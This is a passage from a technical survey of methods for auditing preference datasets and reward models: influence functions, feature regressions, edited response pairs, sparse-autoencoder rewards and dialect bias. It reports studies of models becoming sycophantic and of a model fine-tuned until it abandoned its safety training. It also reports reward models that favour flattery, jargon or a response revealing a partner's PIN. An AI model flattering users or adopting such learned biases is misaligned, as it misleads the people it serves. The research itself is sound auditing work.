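4. Select the pairs that are easy on both maps and that both surface classifiers get right.

The number of selected pairs means little unless it is compared with the number expected by chance. If 60% of 10,000 pairs are easy for honesty and 50% are easy for helpfulness, about 3,000 would be easy for both by chance. An overlap of 4,200 could mean that many pairs have one response that is better in every way. It would be more suspicious if the surface classifiers predicted both labels correctly much more often on these pairs than on the rest. The auditor should include pairs whose two labels favor different responses, because a feature such as length can help a response on one objective and hurt it on the other.

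A pair can be easy without involving a shortcut. Suppose one response gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other gives Sydney. A reward model built on a good language model may rank the correct response higher from the first epoch because the base model already contains the fact. Some of the easy WinoGrande examples are also easy for people, such as a sentence about a man who bought roses instead of carnations because they were more beautiful.

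A surface classifier's success doesn't show that the reward model relies on surface features. If the longer response wins 65% of pairs, a classifier that always picks the longer one is right about all of those, including the ones where the longer response won on its content. To test whether the reward model relies on length, the auditor could rewrite the two responses to equal length and see whether the reward model's confidence falls.

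Shortcuts can also make correctly labeled pairs hard. A reward model that has learned to favor length will do poorly on pairs where the shorter response rightly won. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of all pairs, and a developer discards the hardest tenth as likely labeling errors. If the shorter response won in all the discarded pairs, the longer one now wins 89% of the remainder, so the cleanup has strengthened the shortcut.

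### Influence functions

A map describes how a model learned a pair, but not how the pair changed the model's behavior elsewhere. Measuring that directly means removing the pair, retraining the model and comparing the results, which takes too much compute to repeat for every pair in a large dataset. An *influence function* estimates the effect of removing the pair from a single trained model. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the idea comes from 1974 work in robust statistics, and Koh and Liang introduced it to deep learning in 2017.

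Start with a model whose parameters θ minimize the average loss over n training examples. Now give example k a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum, the gradient of the total loss must still be zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_k(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Here L is the average training loss and ℓ_k is the loss on example k. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 shows how fast the parameters move:

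$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_k$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The same extra weight moves the parameters further in a flat direction than in a steep one. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the influence of example k on that test example:

$$\mathcal{I}(k,\text{test}) = -\nabla \ell_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_k$$

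A positive value means that more weight on example k raises the test loss. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −𝓘/n.

For two objectives, the training example comes from one and the test example from the other. For example, a reward model might have a single parameter θ, which it adds to the score of the longer response. It trains on 100 helpfulness pairs, and the longer response wins 70 of them. The loss is lowest when the model predicts a 0.7 probability that the longer response wins, and the second derivative there is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The gradient for a pair that the longer response won is −0.3.

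The test example is an honesty pair in which the *shorter* response is the honest one, which makes its gradient +0.7. The influence of one helpfulness pair won by the longer response is therefore

$$-\,0.7 \times \frac{1}{0.21} \times (-0.3) = 1.0$$

The formula predicts that removing this helpfulness pair lowers the honesty loss by 1.0/100, or 0.01. Retraining on the other 99 pairs lowers it by 0.01005. For 20 such pairs, the predictions add up to 0.20, while retraining without all 20 lowers the loss by 0.223. The estimate becomes less accurate as the change to the dataset grows, even for a model with one parameter.

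### The DataInf approximation

A reward model with ten million trainable parameters would have a Hessian with 100 trillion entries. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid storing or inverting it. They start with three steps that were already common:

- They replace the Hessian with the average of g_i g_iᵀ, where g_i is the gradient of example i. This needs only first derivatives, and it is justified for losses that are the negative logarithm of a probability.
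- They treat each layer of the network separately.
- They add a small constant λ to the diagonal, because the matrix has no inverse when there are more parameters than examples.

Their own step is to swap the order of averaging and inverting:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

Each matrix on the right has a simple inverse:

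$$\big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + g_i^\top g_i}\Big)$$

After multiplying this by the test gradient and the training gradient, only products between pairs of gradients remain, and these are cheap to compute.

DataInf averages the inverses instead of inverting the average, which gives a different result. In the one-parameter example, the squared gradient is 0.09 for each of the 70 pairs that the longer response won and 0.49 for each of the other 30. The average is 0.21, the same as the second derivative, and its inverse is 4.8. The average of the inverses is 8.4, so without the constant λ, DataInf would overstate every influence by 76%. The ranking of examples stays the same with a single parameter, but it can change with millions of parameters because the error differs by direction.

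Kwon and colleagues prove an upper bound on DataInf's error, and the bound grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. They recommend the method for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. On one sentence-comparison dataset, with the smallest LoRA setting, DataInf's values had a correlation of 0.64 with exact calculations of the layer-by-layer formula. Ignoring the Hessian gave a correlation of 0.50. On another dataset, DataInf computed 4,500 influence values in 13 seconds, while the exact calculation took more than three hours. The 0.64 correlation doesn't show whether the formula is right for a language model, because DataInf's values were compared with the formula's results rather than with the effects of actual retraining.

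### HH-RLHF training and five measures of trustworthiness

In an early study, *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) used DataInf to explain changes in objectives that the training labels did not cover. They trained the 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameter versions of Pythia, and Llama-7B, on about 100,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model to imitate the winning responses, then trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that used a separate reward model. They tested the models before training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after DPO or PPO.

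| Property | Test | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | Share of 1,152 stereotyped statements that the model agrees with | +150% |
| Ethics | Share of 983 immoral actions that the model fails to call immoral | −31% (an improvement) |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA, as multiple choice | −25% |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal details that the user had asked the model to keep private | +12% |
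| Toxicity | Highest toxicity score among five continuations of a sentence | No clear change |

These are relative changes. For example, the share of immoral actions the models missed fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO. The fall in truthfulness may be only a few percentage points, because the questions have four or five options and small models often score not far above chance.

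Most of the change in agreement with stereotypes and in truthfulness came from supervised fine-tuning, while most of the increase in privacy leaks came from PPO and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning uses the preference labels only to choose which response to imitate, and the model never sees the losing one. The cause could therefore be something that winning and losing responses share, such as the style of an obliging assistant. Fine-tuning a second model on the losing responses would test this. If its agreement with stereotypes rose just as much, the labels would not be responsible.

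### Agreement with users as an explanation

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that training on HH-RLHF, especially the helpful part, made the models more inclined to agree with users. This would affect the stereotype test, which presents a statement, prompts the model to agree or disagree, and counts agreement as bias. The share of such answers rose from below 40% to over 80%. A model could get the higher score by agreeing with everything, without acquiring new beliefs about groups of people.

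The same tendency could explain the improvement in ethics. On the ethics test, the model answers whether an action is against human morality, and "yes" is always correct because all 983 actions are immoral. A model that answers "yes" more often would therefore appear more biased on the stereotype test and more ethical on the ethics test. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test and reversed statements to the stereotype test would distinguish a tendency to answer "yes" from real changes in fairness and moral judgment.

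A habit of saying "yes" also differs from sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and adopt their opinions. The stereotype prompt doesn't present the statement as the user's own view, so responses to it are weak evidence about whether the model defers to users.

Recent work on sycophancy supports the finding that much of the change comes before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, which all have published checkpoints from each training stage. On three sycophancy tests, the models already scored at least 92% as high after supervised fine-tuning as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

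The effect of supervised fine-tuning on sycophancy depended on the test. On a test of excessive support for the user's self-image, scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84%. On a test of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, scores fell for all three models, from 59–78% to 51–61%. "Agreement with the user" therefore covers several behaviors, and training can move them in opposite directions.

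### What the attribution scores added

To connect these changes to training examples, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju adapted DataInf to each stage. They used the ordinary language-modeling loss for supervised fine-tuning, the DPO loss for DPO, and the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss for PPO. The test examples were pairs of answers the model gave before and after the stage. Because they had trained all the parameters, they first converted the models to an approximate LoRA form.

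They then summarized the influence values I_i of all n training examples in one *contribution score*:

$$\bar{C} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{I_i}{\max_j |I_j|}$$

The score lies between −1 and 1, and a high score means that many training examples pushed the model in the direction it actually changed. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju take the match between these scores and the test results as support for the method. This support is weak, because training on these examples caused the change, so their average push should be in the same direction.

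The size of the score is also hard to interpret because it depends on the single most influential example. If 1,000 examples all have an influence of −1, the score is 1. If one of them has an influence of −100 instead, the score drops to 0.011, even though the total influence is stronger. The researchers note that a small score usually means that a few examples had most of the influence. The scores therefore can't be used to rank how strongly the dataset affected stereotypes, truthfulness and privacy.

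For individual examples, the study picked HH-RLHF pairs that looked likely to harm each property and then looked up their scores, which mostly fit expectations. A stronger test would start from the highest-scoring pairs, have people judge them without knowing the scores, and then retrain without them. The study suggests using the scores to remove harmful examples but doesn't try this in its main experiments. It provides good evidence that training on HH-RLHF changed the test results, but weak evidence about which pairs were responsible.

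### Influence functions applied to human feedback

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) later tested influence functions on reward models trained on data with known labeling errors. They used 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF, flipping 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer response in one version and 4.17% to favor the more sycophantic response in another. They trained the reward models with LoRA and used a faster variant of DataInf to find the flipped pairs.

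The choice of test examples was crucial. The length test set had 2,629 pairs in which the winning response was helpful and short. The sycophancy test set had 171 pairs in which it was helpful and objective. A training pair counted as suspicious if it raised the loss on these sets. The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one. The AUC was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.60 for methods based on outliers or on the reward model's uncertainty.

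An AUC of 0.80 still leaves many false alarms when flipped labels are rare. If a cutoff caught half of the pairs flipped for length and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, about three quarters of the flagged pairs would have their original labels. None of the comparison methods ranked the pairs by difference in length, which would take almost no compute and might find the length flips equally well.

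Min and colleagues then searched the original HH-RLHF labels for length bias and had people check the 100 most suspicious pairs. The reviewers judged 47 to be mislabeled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. This is the best evidence that influence functions can find real problems in preference data. But 38 of the 100 suspicious labels were correct. Influence measures whether a pair conflicts with the test set, and a correctly labeled pair can conflict with it because the longer response really was better.

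The same procedure would work for two objectives, with training pairs from one and test pairs from the other. But the test pairs need to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took test pairs from HelpSteer2 instead of HH-RLHF, the AUC fell to 0.62. An auditor who used HH-RLHF for helpfulness and TruthfulQA for honesty would probably have a similar problem. The number of test pairs matters less, since 50 were enough to detect the bias.

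Min and colleagues also used influence in a simulation to correct how a labeler weighs different objectives. A simulated expert and non-expert judged HelpSteer2 responses with different weights on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers adjusted the non-expert's weights using the influence of the non-expert's pairs on a small set labeled by the expert, and agreement between the two labelers rose by 15.8%. Both labelers used the same scores for each objective, so the simulation leaves out the halo effect and other errors in the scores.

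Removing suspicious pairs has been less successful. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a small reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Removing the 10% with the most harmful influence raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. A simpler method that ignores the Hessian was better at finding the most *helpful* pairs. Removing the top 30% ranked by that method lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% ranked by influence functions left it at about 56%.

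### How reliable the estimates are

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss there curves upward in every direction. Both assumptions are usually false for language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested whether the estimates are still useful. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, which undid most of its safety training, and then tried to find the examples that caused its harmful answers.

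When half the data was harmful, DataInf's top-ranked example was harmful 92.5% of the time. With 20 harmful examples among 250, the figure fell to 7.3%, slightly below the 8% expected by chance. A method that compared the model's internal representations of the texts found a harmful example 97.7% of the time.

That comparison favors methods that look for similar texts, because the correct answer was always an example of the same type as the test. When objectives are unintentionally correlated, the training pairs responsible may look nothing like the test. A helpfulness pair about recipes could teach a preference for length that affects an honesty question about history, and a search for similar texts would miss that pair.

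Results also vary a lot between studies. Kwon and colleagues report that 99.7% of DataInf's top-ranked examples came from the right category on a dataset of sentence transformations with ten categories. Li, Zhao and colleagues found 24.4% using a smaller Llama 2 model and a dataset from the same paper.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test. They trained small GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then removed every sentence their filters identified as having a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and trained again. They kept only the test questions that the model trained on the full data got right and the other got wrong, which was evidence that the removed sentences mattered. Then they checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences.

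On average, the removed sentences had more influence than the rest. They made up as much as 86% of the ten most influential sentences for sentences like "There are few cars", but only about 30% for reflexive pronouns and at most 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". A list of influential pairs will therefore probably include many that have only part of the feature an auditor is looking for.

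For some properties, the method worked only when Sindlinger and colleagues compared a training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence with its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. Preference pairs contain such a contrast by design, but their two responses usually differ in many ways. Test pairs that differ only in honesty, with the same length and tone, should give more specific results.

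### Removing or rewriting the flagged examples

An influence score predicts the effect of changing a training example's weight, so it can be tested by changing the weight and retraining. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ran this test on four language models for one behavior, which was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest or lowest influence on that behavior, then deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce the expected pattern either.

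Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. The models declined more often when Luo and colleagues replaced the responses with refusals, and less often when they replaced them with answers. Both effects were larger than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. Influence was therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though its predictions about weights failed. But rewriting adds new information to the dataset, so its success doesn't show that the original responses caused the behavior.

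If the two objectives are helpfulness and honesty, an auditor could rewrite the most influential helpfulness pairs so that both responses have the same length and format, retrain, and measure honesty again. Rewriting an equal number of random pairs in the same way would show whether the selection mattered. Repeating the training runs would show how much the result varies by chance.

Reading the flagged pairs may not reveal what they have in common. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained on preference pairs can acquire sycophancy from the models that wrote the responses, even when the pairs look neutral. The experiments cover two families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. An auditor of such a dataset would see no flattery in the responsible pairs and would need other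 methods to identify the feature that the reward model or policy learned from them.

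## Finding the features that reward models respond to

When the training pairs look neutral, an auditor can study the finished reward model instead, since it will score any text. In the basic procedure, the auditor describes each response by a fixed list of features, such as length, tone and formatting, then fits a regression that predicts each objective's reward from those features. A feature with a large coefficient for two objectives may link them.

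### Regression on a list of features

Let r_k(x, y) be the reward for objective k when the response to prompt x is y, and let f_j(x, y) be the value of feature j. The regression is

$$r_k(x,y) = \alpha_{k,x} + \sum_j \beta_{kj}\, f_j(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

The coefficient β_kj is the change in reward associated with a one-unit increase in feature j when the other listed features stay the same. The constant α_{k,x} absorbs everything that depends only on the prompt, so the coefficients come from comparing responses to the same prompt. Ghazaryan and Dönmez don't compare score differences across reward models because the models use different scales. An auditor should standardize the rewards and features before comparing models.

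Here are invented coefficients for two standardized rewards:

| Feature | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.120 |
| Bulleted or numbered list | +0.15 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Legal or medical warning | −0.10 | +0.35 | −0.035 |
| Agreement with the user | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.010 |

If the features are uncorrelated with one another, each product is that feature's contribution to the correlation between the two rewards. The contributions add up to −0.145, and most of that comes from length.

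A combined reward can hide such a link. With equal weights, the coefficient for length is only 0.05, so the policy gains little by writing longer or shorter responses. If the developer raises the weight on helpfulness to 0.8 and lowers the other to 0.2 to get more helpful responses, the coefficient rises to 0.26, and the responses will probably get longer too.

Regression estimates of how a reward model responds to each feature become much less reliable when the features correlate. The standard measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features predict. If the regression has two features, length and lists, and they correlate at 0.9, the factor is 5.3, which makes the standard errors 2.3 times as large as they would be with uncorrelated features.

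More data can make up for larger standard errors, but not for a missing feature. If the auditor leaves lists out of the regression, length gets a coefficient of 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, and the auditor will report a preference for length that the reward model doesn't have.

### Intended and unintended features in SEAL

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of regression on two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The developers trained the earlier model on web answers, summaries and instructions, and the later one on the same data plus HH-RLHF. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to label the features of both responses in all 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF. They distinguish *target features*, which developers intend to reward (here helpfulness and harmlessness), from *spoiler features*, which a model accidentally learns to reward. They call a feature's regression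 coefficient its *feature imprint*.

| Feature of the response | Imprint before HH-RLHF | Imprint after HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |

The later model scores a harmless response about two points higher than a harmful one whose other features are the same, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2. Comparing it with the earlier model separates the effects of HH-RLHF training from what the reward model already rewarded. Eloquence, for example, had a large imprint that HH-RLHF training reduced.

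The later model's coefficients suggest that it penalizes honesty and coherence, which is odd because the winning responses in HH-RLHF were more often honest than the losing ones (96.3% against 93.5%) and more often coherent (87.3% against 79.8%). The estimates are precise, so this isn't noise. But GPT-4 Turbo probably marked few incoherent responses as helpful, so the coefficient for coherence may depend on an unusual set of texts. A missing feature could also be responsible, since response length isn't on the list. The table therefore does not establish that HH-RLHF teaches reward models to penalize honesty.

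The feature labels are another weak point. Revel and colleagues had two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, relabel 1% of the data. Their labels agreed closely with GPT-4 Turbo's for harmlessness, but some of the labels for sentiment and eloquence, the two style features with the largest imprints, were entirely uncorrelated. The labels are also coarse. GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs, so the imprints of the target features depend on the other 27%.

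SEAL analyzes one reward that mixes two objectives. Running the same regression on the separate helpful and harmless reward models of Tanwar and Atanasova would show which features have opposite signs in the two models. It would also help test the suggestion that a single surface feature explains their mirror-image results.

Revel and colleagues also had Mistral 7B reword 1% of the conversations without changing their meaning. The later reward model matched the human choice on 71% of pairs, down from 74%. Of the features they tracked, only sentiment was significantly related to the new errors. When rewording made the winning response less positive, the odds of an error rose by 13%.

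### Editing one feature at a time

If two responses differ in only one feature, any difference in reward must come from that feature. Some features are easy to isolate by replacing a single word. For example, Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared scores on 240 pairs of sentences that were identical except for a male or female pronoun. Features like vagueness are harder to isolate because changing them means rewriting the whole response, which changes many other features too.

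Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used rewritten pairs to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer, because a reward model that scored a jargon-filled rewrite above the original might have been responding to the rewriting model's grammar instead of the jargon.

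Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which response was better. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three language models used as judges. The models favored the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%, which the paper calls the miscalibration rate. Choosing at random would give about 50% on both measures.

The averages combine features with very different results. Reward models and people both strongly favored lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The judges favored the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models favored it slightly less often than people did.

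Across the five features, the mean correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for humans on the edited pairs and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of this difference in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response had a list, that response won 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. They suggest that reward models turn small imbalances like these into much stronger preferences.

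The evidence for this amplification is weaker than it looks, because the measures count how often each version scores higher, not by how much. A reward model that gave a 0.01-point bonus for jargon would score the jargon version higher in every pair if nothing else differed. In ordinary pairs, where the responses differ in many ways, such a small bonus would rarely change which response scores higher. A better measure of strength would be the average change in score divided by the typical spread of scores among responses to the same prompt.

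An edit can also change more than the intended feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues show an example of each edit to an answer about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds types of exercise and a recommended duration, which some readers would find useful. The sycophantic version has 24 words instead of 9 and no longer mentions research. An auditor should therefore measure all the listed features in both versions and discard pairs in which a second feature changed substantially.

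All seven models in the study score overall quality, so an auditor looking for links between objectives would need to score the same edited pairs with a separate reward model for each objective. If padding raised the helpfulness reward by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered the harmlessness reward by 0.2, both rewards would respond to length. This would be stronger evidence than two regression coefficients, because a feature left out of the regression could affect the result only if the edit had changed it.

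### A reward model built from sparse features

Regression and edited pairs both require someone to think of the feature first. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid this with a reward model called SARM, which uses the kind of sparse autoencoder described earlier for searching datasets. They built it in four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activity from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each text sequence so that the features describe the passage as a whole.
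2. Remove all the layers after the middle one and attach the autoencoder there.
3. Add a final layer that gives each feature a weight.
4. Train the weights and the remaining Llama layers on 80,000 preference pairs while keeping the autoencoder fixed.

The reward is then an exact weighted sum of the features:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i(x,y)$$

Here z_i is the activation of feature i at the end of the response, and w_i is its weight. The version with 8 billion parameters has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The sum accounts for the entire reward, whereas a regression on a handful of features leaves part of it unexplained.

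Zhang and colleagues named the features by collecting texts that activate each one and having GPT-4o describe what the texts have in common. One feature with a positive weight was active on calculations and programming, and another on ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Some features were active too rarely to interpret.

To validate SARM, Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of several safety-related features. Rewards shifted on the targeted texts and changed little elsewhere, which shows that the chosen features are fairly specific to safety. The test is weaker evidence that GPT-4o's descriptions of the features are correct, because changing a feature's weight always changes the reward of texts that activate it, however the feature is described. SARM also did better than conventional reward models on RewardBench 2, so its design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

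SARM also explains only its own rewards. A developer who wants to understand an existing reward model would have to train a replacement, which might have learned different preferences. For two objectives, one could train two sets of weights on the same features and look for features with large weights in both. The Llama layers would also have to stay fixed, because otherwise feature 60,427 might respond to different texts in the two models.

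### Objectives discovered from a training run

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, look for features in the policy's behavior instead. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in training. It describes the reward as a short weighted list of plain-language objectives, such as "increase response length and verbosity", and builds the list one objective at a time:

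1. Find the prompts for which the current list predicts the reward worst.
2. Show a language model how the policy's responses to those prompts changed over training, and have it propose new objectives.
3. Choose the proposal that most reduces the prediction error.
4. Keep it only if several language models, given just its description, score responses similarly, and if the policy's average score on it follows a smooth trend over training.

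Chen and colleagues validated the method by training a new policy on the discovered list and scoring its responses with the original reward. In every setting, the new policy achieved over 90% of the score of a policy trained on the original reward. The settings included public reward models and rewards that the researchers had built from three known objectives.

The 90% overstates how much of the improvement the discovered list reproduces, because the ratio doesn't subtract the starting model's score. If training on the original reward raises the score from 8 to 10, and training on the list raises it from 8 to 9, the ratio is 90% even though the list achieved only half of the improvement. A good fit also doesn't rule out other lists. If length and detail always increase together, a list with either one could fit equally well.

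Two human studies gave positive but modest results. In one, participants saw example responses and picked the matching objective from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the examples were chosen at random. In the other, participants saw a response from the original policy and picked the most similar of four alternatives. They picked the response from the policy trained on Obj-Disco's list more often than any other, 35.6% of the time compared with 25% expected by chance.

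The most relevant result for separately labeled objectives is a direct link between a helpfulness reward and harmlessness. Obj-Disco found that a public reward model for helpfulness rewarded specific advice and longer responses, but also more permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. In 58.8% of 34 trials, the method found an objective that a language model judged to be misaligned. Asking a language model to list objectives in one step never produced one.

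A list of 15 objectives that Chen and colleagues wrote in advance did nearly as well, at 44.1%. The difference is five trials out of 34, so it could be due to chance. When an auditor has a good idea of what might go wrong, a hand-written list may be enough. Obj-Disco is more useful for features that nobody expected, though a single run can easily miss them.

### Dialect as a link between harmlessness and fairness

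Auditors can easily leave dialect off a list of features, but it can link harmlessness labels to fairness. African American Language (AAL), also known as African American English, is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. If raters mistake AAL for rudeness, the harmlessness labels will penalize it, and a model trained on those labels may treat people who use AAL worse.

Hate speech researchers found this problem before reward models were common. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of labeled tweets, one with about 25,000 and the other with about 100,000, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American Language correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

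Classifiers trained on these labels learned the association. The first marked 46.3% of inoffensive AAL tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. The second wrongly marked 26.0% of AAL tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of tweets in white-aligned English.

Sap and colleagues then tested whether the raters were partly responsible for the correlation. Workers rated 1,351 tweets on whether anyone might find them offensive, with 0 for no, 0.5 for maybe and 1 for yes. The average rating for AAL tweets fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when the instructions pointed out the dialect. Since the tweets were the same, some of the original correlation probably came from raters who misread the dialect. But some workers may have given lower ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from correcting misreadings.

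### Dialect in reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, after removing programming questions. They translated the prompts and responses from what they call White Mainstream English (WME) into African American Language (AAL), using rules for grammar and for spellings that reflect pronunciation. AAL speakers had checked both sets of rules. Mire and colleagues assumed that the better response in each pair stayed better after translation.

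All 17 reward models were less accurate in AAL than in WME, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some of the new errors concerned safety. Given a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored the refusal higher in WME but scored the response that revealed the PIN higher in AAL. A reward model can therefore penalize a dialect and also judge harmlessness less accurately in it.

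Mire and colleagues measured the penalty for African American Language (AAL) by comparing the scores of the same response in AAL and White Mainstream English (WME). Every model scored WME higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. When they repeated the test on 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored WME higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference.

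Mire and colleagues think the difference is probably partly due to the type of text, since the human-written pairs are mostly tweets and have no prompts. Another explanation is that reward models prefer original text to rewritten text. In the RewardBench pairs, the WME version is the original and the AAL version is a rule-based translation, which raters in earlier work found only moderately natural (3.01 out of 5). In 2,019 of the human-written pairs, the AAL tweet is the original and the WME version is the rewrite. Translating the RewardBench responses into AAL and then back into WME, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' double rewriting, would make the comparison fairer.

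Correlations gave a somewhat different result for the human-written texts. For nine of the 17 models, texts with more AAL features got lower rewards. This is weaker evidence than the paired comparison because it comes from comparing texts on different topics.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) varied the dialect of the *question* between standard English and African American Language (AAL) and kept the correct answer the same. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different average scores to the two versions, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. Scores were higher with standard English for algorithm problems and with AAL for logic and planning problems.

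Yang's result is consistent with the penalty Mire and colleagues found for responses in AAL. It also may not matter much for training. If a question in AAL lowers the scores of all its answers equally, the drop doesn't change which answers training favors. Dialect in the question matters when it changes which answer scores higher, as in the iPhone example.

These studies used reward models for general quality, so the link between harmlessness labels and dialect in modern reward models is still only inferred from the older classifiers. An auditor could train separate reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness labels and score the same translated responses with both. If only the harmlessness model penalized AAL, the harmlessness labels would be the likely source of the penalty.

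Such an audit should treat automated tone labels with caution. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that sentiment labels differed between the African American Language (AAL) and standard versions of the same text in 15% to 53% of pairs. If an auditor includes sentiment in the regression and the labels mark AAL as more negative, the regression can attribute a dialect penalty to tone.

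A general harmlessness score can also miss such problems. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested five leading reward models on safety questions in five risk categories, and four of the models did worst on discrimination. Those models chose the safe response in 76% to 86% of the discrimination pairs, compared with 90% to 96% of the pairs about dangerous information.

### Features that are legitimate for one objective

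A feature that affects two rewards may be spurious in only one, or in neither. SEAL counts refusal as a spoiler feature, but a harmlessness label should often reward refusing a dangerous request. Refusing a safe request makes the response less helpful without making it safer. A single coefficient for refusal averages over both kinds of request, so an auditor should fit a separate regression for each.

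It is harder to decide whether a reward model should respond to dialect. Mire and colleagues found that all 17 reward models preferred a WME response even when the prompt was in AAL. A developer might want the model to answer in the user's dialect, but Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A preference for WME could therefore be legitimate in a helpfulness reward if it matches what users want. It would still be spurious in a harmlessness reward, because the same content is no more dangerous in AAL.

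Edited pairs can help decide such cases if people judge them separately for each objective. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people only which response was better overall. An auditor could instead ask one group which version is more helpful and another which is more honest. If people find instructions easier to follow as a list but no more honest, a reward for lists is justified in the helpfulness model and spurious in the honesty model.

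## Experiments that change one behavior inside a model and measure the others

Researchers can test for entanglement in a trained language model by steering its internal activity toward one behavior, such as truthfulness, and checking whether its answers to questions about fairness, safety or politics also change.

### Estimating and applying a direction

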